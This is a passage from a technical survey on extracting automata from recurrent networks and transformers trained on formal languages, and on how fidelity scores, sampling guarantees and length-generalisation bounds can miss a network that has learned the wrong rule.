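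These failures probably come at least partly from the clustering. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vectors for different states of an LSTM or GRU may not form separate clusters. Weiss and colleagues recovered all seven grammars with L*. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) obtained correct automata for grammars 5 and 6 by applying k-means with 20 clusters to simple recurrent networks. They also trained their networks differently, on 100,000 strings of 100 symbols with a label for every prefix.

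### Automata that are more accurate than their networks

For detecting brittle rules, the successful extractions can be more misleading than the failed ones. In the 2017 study, Wang and colleagues followed a network through its training on grammar 4 and also tested it on strings of 200 symbols:

| Passes through the training data | Network on 3–15 symbols | Network on 200 symbols | Extracted automaton on 200 symbols |
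|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 99% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 40 | 100% | 1.0% | 100% |
| 70 | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |

(Their caption calls these figures errors, but a perfect network scores 1.0, so they must be accuracies.)

Almost every random string of 200 symbols contains 000, so a network that scores 1% accepts nearly all the strings it should reject. After 30 passes, the automaton makes the same mistake, so it exposes the failure. After 40 passes, the automaton correctly represents grammar 4, but the network still makes the mistake. Anyone who examined only the automaton would conclude that the network had learned the grammar, and the held-out score on short strings would seem to confirm it.

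A likely reason is that an automaton returns to the same few states however long the string is, while a network's state vector can drift a little with every symbol. The drift may be harmless over 15 symbols, but over 200 it can carry the vector into the wrong region.

Wang and colleagues also report extracted automata that were less accurate than their networks on short strings but more accurate on long ones. Two small networks reached 100% accuracy on the short test strings of grammars 3 and 4, while the automata extracted from them scored 93% and 98%. As the strings grew to 200 symbols, the networks made more errors and the automata made fewer.

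The automata's improvement is less impressive because the long test strings were almost all invalid. Under grammar 4, about 21% of strings with 20 symbols are valid, but fewer than one in ten million strings with 200 symbols are. Wang and colleagues kept these natural proportions, so their samples of 100,000 long strings would contain practically no valid ones, and an automaton that rejected everything would match the perfect scores in the table. The networks' scores of 1% are still real failures.

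### Measuring fidelity and correctness separately

An extracted automaton needs two scores: its fidelity to the network and its correctness, meaning its agreement with the intended rule. Take the network from the previous section that accepts strings with an even number of 1s and, wrongly, the string 1000. On the 31 strings with at most four symbols, three possible automata would score as follows:

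| Automaton accepts | Correctness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| strings with an even number of 1s | 31 of 31 | 30 of 31 |
| those strings and 1000 | 30 of 31 | 31 of 31 |
| those strings and 0100 | 30 of 31 | 29 of 31 |

The first automaton best represents the intended rule, and the second best describes the network. The third is as accurate as the network but makes a different mistake, so it has the lowest fidelity.

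If the network is wrong on a share $e_N$ of the strings and the automaton on a share $e_A$, fidelity lies between $1 - e_N - e_A$ and $1 - |e_N - e_A|$. If the automaton is correct on every string, its fidelity equals the network's accuracy, so low fidelity means the network makes errors. Fidelity can reveal these errors only if the sample includes strings on which the network fails. For the grammar 4 network after 40 passes, a sample of short strings would not include any.

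Small differences of this kind are common. Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained a GRU to accept strings that contain 00. The GRU was right on 95% of strings, while the automaton extracted from it was right on 99% and agreed with the GRU on 95%.

Low fidelity can also come from a bad extraction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, swapped the labels of four training strings and measured fidelity for five network designs on grammars 3, 4 and 7. All the networks still had at least 99% accuracy. Most automata agreed with their networks on 89 to 100% of test strings, but those from the MI networks agreed on only 69% for grammar 4 and 40% for grammar 7. By the formula above, an automaton that agrees with a 99% accurate network on 40% of strings is wrong on about 60%. The comparison had only one trial per network, and fidelity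 rose with more clusters.

### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in "Fool's Gold" (1994) that the extracted machine may depend more on the observer than on the network. As Wang and colleagues summarise the argument, two nearly equal state vectors can move apart exponentially fast, so vectors that an observer has grouped together may go to different groups on the same input. The extracted machine's transitions then appear random, although the network is deterministic.

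Suppose a network's state is a single number between 0 and 1, and each symbol doubles it and drops any whole-number part. If an observer cuts the range at 0.5, then 0.24 and 0.26 are in the same group, but they become 0.48 and 0.52, which are in different groups. Cutting the range into quarters separates 0.24 from 0.26 but leaves 0.12 and 0.13 together, and these become 0.24 and 0.26 one step later. Finer cuts only delay the step at which states in the same group separate. The transitions the recipe keeps will therefore depend on where the observer cut the range and which strings were in the sample.

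Wang and colleagues reply that the choice of starting vector hardly mattered once $K$ was large enough. However, they trained a new network from each starting vector, so their result shows that separate training runs led to the same automaton. This is weaker evidence about how nearby vectors behave inside one network.

Weiss and colleagues raised a more practical form of the problem in an early version of their paper, *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017). Methods with a fixed division cannot detect that it is too coarse, so researchers usually try several settings and pick the best automaton by some rule of thumb. If they pick the one that is most accurate on the task, they favour automata that are more correct than the network.

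Refinement driven by counterexamples removes most of the observer's influence. Weiss and colleagues use the regions only to find strings worth testing, and they derive every state from how the network classifies strings. A poor division into regions can therefore end the search too early, but it cannot add a state.

Merrill and Tsilivis avoid both equivalence queries and a fixed number of clusters. They build a tree with one state for every prefix in a small sample of strings and label each state with the network's answer for that prefix. They merge two states if the network accepts both prefixes or rejects both, and the cosine similarity of the two state vectors (a measure of how closely they point in the same direction) exceeds $1-\kappa$. With 300 strings and $\kappa = 0.01$, they found the correct automaton for grammars 1 to 6 in all five runs and for grammar 7 in three. Their k-means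 baseline reached only 57% accuracy on grammar 7.

The observer still chooses $\kappa$. For grammar 2, $\kappa = 0.5$ gave an automaton that accepted only the empty string. A strict threshold is safer because it leaves redundant states that minimisation can remove.

Merrill and Tsilivis also note that Kolen's problem disappears in a fully saturated network, where every component of the state vector is exactly −1 or 1 rather than somewhere in between. A vector with $d$ components then has at most $2^d$ possible values, so the network is itself a DFA. With 100 components, two different state vectors have a cosine similarity of at most 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99 never merges them.

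Trained networks only approach saturation, but longer training may bring them closer. A network trained on grammar 6 had perfect accuracy after both 2 and 20 passes through the data, but after 20 passes the correct automaton could be extracted from far fewer strings. All the networks in these experiments had learned their grammars, so an automaton that matched the network also matched the grammar. The experiments therefore do not show whether state merging would reveal that a network had learned the wrong rule.

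Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, started from the intended automaton rather than extracting one from the network. For about 500 random regular languages, they trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the current state of the language's smallest DFA from the network's state vector. Linear probes did as well as more flexible ones, but neither kind was very accurate. Accuracy rose when they merged a few of the DFA's states. In a simple email language, the first two states they merged both matched runs of the letters a to d, but in different parts of the address.

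This does not answer Kolen, because the researchers supplied the division that the probe looks for. Merging also makes the probe's task easier, although merging states at random helped less. The merged states suggest where to look for errors. For any two states of the smallest DFA, some ending is accepted from one and rejected from the other, so a network that treats the two states as one must misclassify at least one of the resulting strings. Testing such pairs would show whether the network had lost the distinction or the probe had failed to find it.

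### What sampling can guarantee

An exact comparison between network and automaton would settle these doubts, but Wickramasinghe and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable in general. As Merrill and Tsilivis recall, an idealised recurrent network with unlimited precision and running time can perform any computation, so a general test would also decide whether any given program halts. A network on a real computer has finitely many states, so an exact comparison is possible in principle, but a GRU with 16 state components of 32 bits each has up to $2^{512}$ states (about $10^{154}$).

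Sampling offers a weaker guarantee and needs only the network's answers. Angluin showed that random strings can replace equivalence queries, as *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) explains. Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, applied this kind of learning to neural networks. For the $i$-th equivalence query, the learner compares the automaton with the network on

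$$n_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$$

strings drawn independently from a fixed distribution, a formula that da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, also use. If the two agree on all of them, the learner accepts the automaton.

The formula extends the rule of three to repeated checks. An automaton that disagrees with the network on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of strings will match it on all $n_i$ randomly drawn strings with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n_i}$, which equals $\delta/2^i$. Over all queries, these probabilities sum to at most $\delta$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the fifth query needs about 6,460 strings, and the learner has at least a 95% chance of never accepting an automaton that disagrees with the network on more than 0.1% of strings. An automaton accepted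 under this guarantee is called probably approximately correct, or PAC.

The guarantee covers only the distribution from which the strings were drawn, and a limit of 0.1% disagreement can be too lenient. Suppose a network has learned grammar 1 and the sample consists of random strings of ten symbols. An automaton that rejects everything disagrees with the network on one string in 1,024, which is within the limit. Mayr, Yovine and Visca, in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, use PAC automata to check whether a network meets a stated requirement, so the choice of distribution matters there too.

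### Testing the neighbours of correctly classified strings

A DFA can also supply the correct labels for strings close to ones the network already classifies correctly. In the 2018 verification study, Wang and colleagues took strings of 200 symbols that the network classified correctly, as judged by the true DFA. They inserted, deleted or replaced one symbol in each, kept the altered strings whose correct label had not changed, and checked whether the network's classification changed.

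The second-order and MI networks passed for every string on grammars 3, 4 and 7, and the LSTM and GRU passed for at least 96%. The Elman network passed for only 4% of the valid strings of grammar 3. A string fails if the network misclassifies even one of its neighbours, so the Elman network may have misclassified far fewer than 96% of the neighbours. If each string had 300 relevant neighbours and the network had an independent 1% chance of misclassifying each one, only about 5% of strings would pass.

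Wang and colleagues propose using an extracted DFA as the reference for correct answers when the true DFA is unknown. A perfectly faithful automaton would be useless for this because it would repeat the network's errors. An automaton more correct than its network would reveal those errors, but someone would still have to decide which of the two was wrong in each disagreement.

### Newer extraction methods

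Wickramasinghe and colleagues sped up the search through regions. Instead of fitting a support vector machine to split a region, as Weiss and colleagues did, they place a flat boundary halfway between two conflicting vectors, at right angles to the line joining them. For an LSTM trained on grammar 1, this cut the extraction time from 2.18 to 0.23 seconds. Their search stops after ten seconds, after more than ten splits without a counterexample, or once it has gone more than five symbols beyond the length of the last counterexample.

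They then compared networks and automata on every string of up to 15 symbols for two-symbol alphabets, so these fidelity figures do not depend on sampling. For grammar 2, the automaton agreed with the LSTM on every string but had four states instead of three. The scores and the extra state are consistent with a network whose only mistake is rejecting the empty string, which grammar 2 accepts but the training set did not include.

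State merging now also works for networks that read numbers instead of symbols. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) label each transition with an interval chosen in advance, such as all numbers from 0 to 10. If two recorded sequences pass through the same intervals but get different answers from the network, the intervals are too coarse, and the method can detect this.

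Slimi and colleagues report 100% fidelity on the seven Tomita grammars and on seven versions that take numbers as input. The result for grammar 6 shows how a fidelity score can miss errors. The network was 99.89% accurate, while the automaton extracted from it had three states, the number the grammar requires. If that automaton is correct, it must disagree with the network on some strings, so either the fidelity test included none of those strings or the score was rounded up to 100%.

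Da Silva and Yovine extract automata for languages with nested brackets, which no DFA can recognise. Their method needs only accept-or-reject answers, so it also works on transformers. An earlier method recorded every string with unmatched brackets as rejected, without running the network on it. For one transformer trained on balanced brackets, that method produced a two-state automaton. When da Silva and Yovine also ran the transformer on unbalanced strings, the automaton grew to 53 states, because the transformer accepted some of them. Each such string proves that the transformer has not learned the rule. Finding none would have been weaker evidence that it had, because the strings came from the extraction algorithm's own queries rather than a fixed distribution.

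## Transformers trained on regular languages: a perfect score for the wrong language

Most of the extraction methods so far rely on a recurrent network's state vector. A transformer has no such vector, so researchers have to treat something else as its state.

*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) uses the vector of numbers that the transformer computes just before its output layer. This vector determines the answer, because the output layer only applies a fixed formula to it. The transformer computes the vector from the whole prefix rather than from an earlier state, but the search that Weiss and colleagues designed for recurrent networks still works because it needs only one vector per prefix.

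Many experiments train transformers to do something other than accept or reject strings. Adriaensen and Maene therefore extract a Moore machine, which is a DFA with a label on each state in place of "accept" or "reject". The labels depend on the training task. For the language 01, repeated any number of times, three common tasks give these labels:

| Situation | Predict the state | Accept or reject | Predict what may come next |
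|---|---|---|---|
| start, or after a complete 01 | state 1 | accept | 0 or the end |
| after a 0 that still needs its 1 | state 2 | reject | 1 |
| after a mistake | state 3 | reject | nothing |

State 3 is a garbage state, which means no continuation can make the string valid again. The only change L* needs to learn such a machine is to record labels in its table.

### Turning the transformer into a recurrent network first

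In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) train a recurrent network to imitate both the transformer's answers and the internal vector behind them, then extract an automaton from the recurrent network. Adriaensen and Maene object that the regions in the search then belong to the recurrent network rather than the transformer. They also consider the recurrent network unnecessary, because a transformer that recognises a regular language must already represent that language's states in some form.

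Zhang and colleagues partly answer this objection by comparing the final automaton with the transformer. The two agreed on every test string for eight of sixteen languages. For four languages that the transformer had failed to learn, they agreed on only 69 to 76% of test strings. Any single string is still weaker evidence because the mistake may come from the imitator, though running the string through the transformer would show whether it does.

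Their result for Parity, the language of strings with an odd number of 1s, is hard to interpret. The transformer was right on 50% of strings, and the imitator agreed with the transformer on 50%. But the automaton extracted from the imitator agreed with the transformer on 99.6%, so it must have agreed with the imitator on only about half. Perhaps the transformer gave almost every string the same answer, and the automaton happened to give that answer too. In that case, the 99.6% would not be evidence that the method can capture a rule.

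For languages the transformer learned imperfectly, the automata had around 30 states. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformer memorised particular sequences, but scattered mistakes by either network would also produce a large automaton, just as one wrong string, 1000, increased the number of states from two to seven.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained imitator with an exact calculation for one-layer transformers. Attention computes a weighted average over the symbols so far, which is one sum divided by another, and a recurrent network can update both sums as it reads. However, the weights depend on the last symbol of the string, so the construction works only for one fixed last symbol. When the string grows, all the weights change and the network has to restart both sums.

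Agarwal and colleagues next build a weighted automaton, which has numbers on its transitions and assigns each string a number, such as a probability. To do this, they fill a table similar to the one in L*, with prefixes as rows, endings as columns and the network's numerical output in each cell. If every row is a combination of the same few rows, a small weighted automaton can reproduce the table.

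The table needs a row and a column for every string up to a chosen length. With two symbols and a maximum length of ten, it has about 4.2 million cells. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a maximum length of two already gives 2.5 billion rows. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on a real transformer.

### Correct machines from models that fail on long strings

Adriaensen and Maene did run theirs, on small one-layer transformers. For each language they trained three models to predict the state after every symbol, using 10,000 strings of 32 symbols, and tested them on 1,000 strings of 100 symbols. Besides Parity, the languages were:

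- Ones, the strings that contain only 1s, and First, the strings that start with 1.
- Balanced parentheses nested at most one or two deep, with 0 as the opening and 1 as the closing parenthesis.
- Grids, in which a marker moves along a row of two or three squares. One symbol moves it left and the other right, and it stays where it is when it meets an edge.

| Language | Accuracy on the last ten positions | Average length before the first mistake | Runs that gave the exact target machine |
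|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 100% | no mistakes | 3 of 3 |
| First | 65% | 59 | 2 of 3 |
| Parentheses, depth 1 | 99.6% | 88 | 3 of 3 |
| Parentheses, depth 2 | 100% | 45 | 3 of 3 |
| Grid, two squares | 100% | no mistakes | 3 of 3 |
| Grid, three squares | 95% | 77 | 3 of 3 |
| Parity | 46% | 17 | 2 of 3 |

The row for parentheses of depth 2 shows that measuring accuracy only at the end of a string can miss earlier mistakes. The models made their first mistake after 45 symbols on average but were always right on the last ten. A likely reason is that most test strings had broken a rule by then, so the correct label for those last symbols was "garbage".

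On Parity, the models did no better than guessing at the end of long strings, even though Adriaensen and Maene favoured performance on long strings by using separate strings of 100 symbols to decide when to stop training. Other researchers have proved that a transformer can compute Parity in principle, but trained transformers repeatedly fail to learn it. One proposed reason is that training favours functions whose answer rarely changes when one symbol changes, whereas Parity's answer always changes.

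The extraction still returned the exact Parity machine in two of the three runs, because the models were right on the short strings the search examined. As with the grammar 4 network in the previous section, the problem showed up only in a comparison on long strings, where the extracted machines agreed with their models on only about half of the last positions.

### Training on valid strings only

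Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, with few examples marked as wrong. To imitate this, Adriaensen and Maene repeated the experiment with valid strings only. The models trained on Ones then scored 0% on the last ten positions of the test strings. Here the extracted machine agreed with the models at every position. It was the intended machine without its garbage state, and it treated a 0 like a 1.

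These models would have scored perfectly on a held-out set of valid strings. Their training data contained no 0s, so nothing in it distinguished "only 1s" from "any string". This is an example of Gold's result about learning from valid strings alone. The models trained on First made the same kind of mistake. They were right on 42% of the last positions, and the extracted machine ignored whether the string began with 0 or 1.

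The results hardly changed for the grids and Parity, which have no garbage state. In these languages, any string can be extended into a valid one, and the models predict a label after each symbol, so valid training strings covered all the states. In languages with a garbage state, valid strings never enter it.

### How sequence accuracy hides the mistake

Sequence accuracy, a common way of scoring models, can hide a missing garbage state even when the test includes invalid strings. At each position, the model predicts which symbols may come next and whether the string may end there. It counts as accepting a string if it predicted that each symbol was possible and then that the string could end. If it predicted that any symbol in the string was impossible, it counts as rejecting the string, whatever it predicts afterwards.

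Suppose the intended language is parentheses of depth 1, and the model has learned the grid with two squares. The left square means that nothing is open, and the right square means that one parenthesis is open. On valid strings the two machines behave identically. On the invalid string 001, which stands for the parentheses ((), their predictions are:

| Read so far | What may really come next | What the grid predicts | Next symbol in the string |
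|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 or the end | 0 or the end | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 00 | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | nothing | 0 or the end | end |

The grid is wrong in the last two rows. The second 0 is invalid, but the marker is already at the edge and stays on the right square, as if that 0 had not occurred. The final 1 moves the marker back to the left square, where the grid predicts that the string may end. Sequence accuracy still counts 001 as rejected and gives the grid a perfect score, because after the first 0 the grid had predicted that only a 1 could follow.

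The same happens with every string. Until the first forbidden symbol, the grid and the intended machine give the same predictions. Both rule out that symbol, and the scoring ignores everything after it. More generally, a grid with $n$ squares gets 100% sequence accuracy on parentheses of depth $n-1$.

The grid recognises the right language only when combined with the scoring rule, which records that a mistake has occurred. The difference would matter if someone used the model's last prediction to decide whether a string was valid, or asked the model to continue a string that already contained an error.

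The method that da Silva and Yovine improved on had a similar flaw, since it recorded malformed strings as rejected without running the network on them. Their method represents a string with nested brackets as a tree, in which each opening bracket has one branch for what it encloses and another for its closing bracket and everything after it. An automaton that reads trees can then describe unlimited nesting. A tree with a missing branch can correspond to a string with an unmatched bracket, so such strings can be tested too.

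Both the old and the new method extracted exactly the right grammar, with the same behaviour on balanced strings, from the balanced-brackets transformer whose automaton grew from two states to 53 in the previous section. But the transformer accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 malformed strings that the new method tried. About half had too many opening parentheses and the rest too many closing ones. None of these errors could appear in the grammar, because a grammar of this type can only describe balanced strings.

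Whenever the transformer accepted a malformed string, the method built more of its queries around that string, so the share of accepted strings, 79%, is not an estimate of the transformer's error rate on malformed strings. To check for false alarms, da Silva and Yovine also tried 24,228 malformed strings on fifteen languages whose exact rules they knew, and none was accepted.

### How long the test strings need to be

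The Parity models failed only on longer strings, so agreement on short strings doesn't prove that two rules are the same. For DFAs, there is a length that suffices. If two DFAs with $m$ and $n$ states agree on all strings of up to $m+n-2$ symbols, they agree on all strings. If a network were known to behave like a DFA with at most 50 states and the intended rule needed a DFA with two, testing all strings of up to 50 symbols would be enough to show whether the network had learned that rule.

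Which languages a transformer can recognise depends on how it rounds numbers. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers using C-RASP, a small programming language that counts how many positions so far meet a condition and compares the counts. To recognise parentheses nested up to four deep, a C-RASP program checks that the number of opening parentheses so far is never less than the number of closing ones or more than four greater, and that the two counts are equal at the end. Transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention recognise exactly the languages that C-RASP can define.

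For these transformers, no algorithm can compute a sufficient test length from the size of the model, even when the model has only two layers. Some finite length is always enough, because there are finitely many programs of a given size, but the length needed grows with size faster than any computable function.

The proof turns equations into strings in which the number of times each letter occurs stands for the value of an unknown. To represent $2 \times 3 = 6$, for example, a string has two x's and then three groups, each with two z's and one y, plus some marker letters. A C-RASP program can check that the groups have the right size by counting. It accepts some string if the equations have a solution in whole numbers and rejects every string otherwise. Anyone who could compute a sufficient test length could run the program on all strings up to that length and find out whether a solution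 exists, but Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide this for every equation.

If the transformer also rounds inside attention, it can count only up to a limit, and there is a bound on how long a string a tester needs to tell two such transformers apart. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that this bound is exponential in the size of the transformer and that no much smaller bound is possible. For example, a one-layer transformer with $p$ bits of precision can accept exactly the strings with at least $2^p$ a's. To distinguish it from one that rejects everything, a tester needs a string with at least that many a's, which is more than a million for $p=20$.

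Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give formulas for the sufficient length $C$ when the transformers round everywhere and have no positional information. They build an automaton that tracks both transformers at once and never returns to a state it has left. Symbols that do not change its state can be removed from a string, so if the two transformers disagree on any string, they also disagree on one no longer than the longest chain of states.

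For an alphabet of $s$ symbols and a transformer with $L$ layers, one of the formulas is

$$C = \binom{rL+s}{s},$$

where $r$ depends on the number format. If $r$ were 1,000, a one-layer transformer on two symbols would need agreement on every string of up to about 500,000 symbols, which nobody could check. Henry and colleagues say that the constants are still too large to give realistic limits for particular models.

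They also prove a version for random strings. Suppose $C$ is 100, the alphabet has two symbols, and two transformers disagree on at most 1% of random strings of up to 271 symbols. The transformers then disagree on less than 3% of random strings at any greater maximum length. Like the rule of three, this gives no assurance about rare strings, such as the valid strings of Ones.

The basic theorem is also restricted to automata that never return to an earlier state. The machine for parentheses of depth 1 switches back and forth between two states, so the theorem does not cover any transformer that has fully learned that language. Henry and colleagues extend it to transformers in which some attention is limited to the last few symbols, but with a larger $C$.

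Other bounds guarantee only approximate agreement. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) studies one-layer transformers and a restricted kind with two layers. It shows that for any long string there is a shorter one on which each transformer behaves almost as it does on the long one, for example because both strings contain each symbol in nearly the same proportion. Transformers that nearly agree on all the shorter strings therefore nearly agree on the long one too.

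For one layer and limited precision, a sufficient length is of the order of

$$\max\left(2^{p/\gamma},\ \frac{M^2\,\Delta^7\,s^6\,\tau^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits, $\gamma$ the smallest gap between different attention scores, $M$ a measure of the size of the weights, and $\varepsilon$ the permitted difference in output. The transformer's information about position repeats every $\Delta$ symbols, and it treats symbols up to $\tau$ positions back specially. With 16 bits and a gap of 0.5, the first term alone is about 4 billion. In the experiments, the error on long strings levelled off as the strings grew, and at a lower level when the training strings were longer. A small difference in output can still turn "accept" into "reject" if the output is close to the threshold, as when a string has just one more 1 than 0s.

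*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) writes long strings compactly by giving each repeated block once, with the number of repetitions. In that notation, the required length is only polynomial for transformers that round everywhere, but the number of training examples can still be exponential in the size of the shortest program for the language.

### Predicting failure from the intended language

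Testers cannot yet use any of these bounds to choose a string length for a real model, but they can use C-RASP to predict which languages transformers will struggle with on longer strings. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 125 regular languages with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. They kept only models with 100% accuracy on held-out strings of the training lengths, so all the models had the same score on the usual test. Accuracy stayed close to 100% on much longer strings for languages that C-RASP can define, but usually collapsed soon after 50 symbols for the others.

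Parity is outside C-RASP because a program can compare counts but cannot test whether a count is odd. Other cases are much less obvious. Yang, Veseli and colleagues compare the language of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, in any order, with the language built the same way from ab and aabb. The two look almost alike, but only the first is in C-RASP.

In the second language, the block aabb has one more a than b both after its first symbol and after its third. Another a may follow the first symbol but not the third, so a program has to tell the two positions apart. It can't do this just by comparing how often an a has put the a's one ahead with how often an a has put them two ahead, because every ab block adds only to the first count and the difference therefore depends on how many ab blocks came earlier. The block bbaa poses the same problem with the letters exchanged, but there the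 comparison works. Every block that starts with b puts the b's first one and then two ahead, so the two counts are equal exactly when the block has passed its midpoint.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues chose the model settings that did best on the longest strings, tried up to 1,000 random starting points per language, and plotted the best successful run. If that run fails on long strings, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, but if it does well, a typical model may still fail. They also removed positional information and placed a separator between symbols to prevent some shortcuts, so ordinary transformers may behave differently.

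Their procedure for deciding whether a regular language is in C-RASP needs only the intended rule, so a developer could run it before training. If the language is outside C-RASP, a perfect score on short strings is a reason to test much longer ones.

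## Transformers with identical test accuracy and different rules

A network can also fail on strings no longer than its training strings if two rules fit the training data equally well. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers on a parentheses task with this ambiguity. They could predict how a transformer would treat unfamiliar strings from its attention. The same group then trained 270 transformers to see which rule each would learn, and whether they could predict that rule from its attention on ordinary strings.

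### Two rules that agree on every training string

For a string of $n$ parentheses, let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ symbols. The equal-count rule accepts the string if

$$o(n) = c(n).$$

The nesting rule accepts it if, in addition,

$$o(j) \ge c(j) \quad \text{for every } j \le n.$$

The equal-count rule and the nesting rule disagree on the string `())(`. The equal-count rule accepts it because it has two parentheses of each kind. The nesting rule rejects it because the first three symbols include two closing parentheses but only one opening parenthesis.

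The group left all strings with equal counts but wrong nesting out of the training data. Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The out-of-distribution test consisted only of the omitted kind of string, and the group measured accuracy by the nesting rule, so a model scores 100% if it rejects all of them and 0% if it accepts all of them. About 16% of all strings of 20 parentheses are of this kind, so an ordinary random sample would have included many of them.

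Each model trained on 200,000 different strings of 2 to 40 parentheses, seeing each string five times. The group trained 270 models, 90 each with one, two and three layers. They used three levels of weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training, and also varied the number of attention heads, the initial weights and the order of the strings. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings, so this test could not distinguish them.

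### What the models learned

On the wrongly nested strings, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%. Three kinds of behaviour stood out:

| Behaviour on wrongly nested strings | Accuracy | Models |
|---|---|---|
| accept all of them | 0% | 66 (61 with one layer, 5 with three) |
| accept those that begin with ( | about 55% | 18 (all with one layer) |
| reject nearly all of them | 90% or more | 28 (15 with two layers, 13 with three) |

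The other 158 models fell outside these groups, and many followed the nesting rule only roughly. Just three of the 270 rejected every wrongly nested string.

The 18 models that went by the first symbol cannot have relied on it alone for ordinary strings. Every correctly nested string begins with an opening parenthesis, but so do half of the invalid training strings, so the first symbol alone would give only about 75% accuracy. A rule that accepts a string if it begins with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses would explain both the models' held-out accuracy and their use of the first symbol. This rule fits all the training data because every invalid training string has unequal counts. Checking the first symbol can change the answer only when the counts are equal and the nesting is wrong, and no such strings appear in training or in the held-out test.

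Many other one-layer models also seem to have relied on the first symbol at some point during training, but weight decay removed this heuristic. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 still had it at the end, while all 60 trained with weight decay learned the equal-count rule. Removing the first-symbol check made these models simpler but moved them further from the nesting rule, because the check had rejected about half of the wrongly nested strings.

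No one-layer model learned nesting, probably because the rule takes two steps. A transformer can compute the balance of opening and closing parentheses at each position in one layer, but it needs another layer to check whether that balance was ever negative. One layer is enough to compare the total counts and check the first symbol. Two-layer models mostly favored nesting, and only 2% of them scored below 20%. Three-layer models varied the most, and 20 of them scored below 10%. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) describes a similar pattern in grammar tasks, where adding layers helped models learn rules based on sentence structure up to a point, beyond which more layers made them worse at it.

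Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the training strings, also changed accuracy on the wrongly nested strings, often by 10 percentage points or more and in the most extreme case by more than 90. Copies of the language model BERT that differ only in such random choices also behave differently on unusual sentences. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports similar differences between runs for transformers trained to count in cycles of two, three or five without writing out their steps. A developer who tests one trained model therefore learns little about how another model trained with the same code will behave.

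### Predicting the rule from attention

Each transformer layer contains one or more attention heads. A head assigns a weight to every position it can draw on, and the weights add up to one. The group examined these weights at the end-of-string marker, where the model gives its answer.

They call a position $j$ a violation if $o(j) < c(j)$, meaning that more parentheses have closed than opened by that point. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold on its weights separates the violations from all other positions, whichever group receives the larger weights. They call a head a hierarchical head if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

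Invalid training strings often contain violations, so this test needs no out-of-distribution strings. Nearly all the hierarchical heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last symbol is itself a violation, and otherwise favours the other positions:

| String | Violations | A violation-detecting head favours | A sign-matching head favours |
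|---|---|---|---|
|)) | positions 3 and 4 | positions 3 and 4 | positions 3 and 4 |
|)((( | position 3 | position 3 | positions 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 |
|)( | position 3 | position 3 | positions 1, 2 and 4 |

The first two strings could appear in training. The third could appear only in the out-of-distribution test.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the wrongly nested strings. But only 68% of the models that rejected more than half had such a head, so lacking one is much weaker evidence about a model's rule than having one. The 96% is partly due to settings in which models normally learned nesting, as all the two-layer models with the strongest weight decay did. Still, the head helped predict behaviour among models with the same depth and weight decay. Wherever such models differed widely in behaviour, the median accuracy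 of those without a hierarchical head was no higher than the bottom quartile of those with one.

The group also tested predictors on models they had set aside. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen other model, so guessing would score 0.5. They tried the hierarchical heads and also general attention statistics that don't measure nesting, such as the share of weight on the last tenth of the positions.

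| Predictor | Randomly chosen models | Models with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For models trained like the earlier ones, the training settings predicted which rule a model had learned better than anything inside the network. Attention helped predict the rule when the settings were new, but with a score of 0.73, the predictor still ranks about one pair of models in four in the wrong order.

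### Disabling the attention patterns

A natural explanation is that hierarchical heads carry out the nesting check. The group tested this by ablation, disabling part of the network to see whether the output depends on it. They made every head spread its attention weight equally over all the positions it could attend to and left the rest of the model unchanged.

When the group disabled the heads, accuracy on the wrongly nested strings fell in models with violation-detecting heads, as expected, but rose in models with sign-matching heads. Sign-matching heads indicated that a model followed the nesting rule, but they made it follow the rule less well. The results were the same when the group disabled one head at a time or replaced each head's weights with its average pattern.

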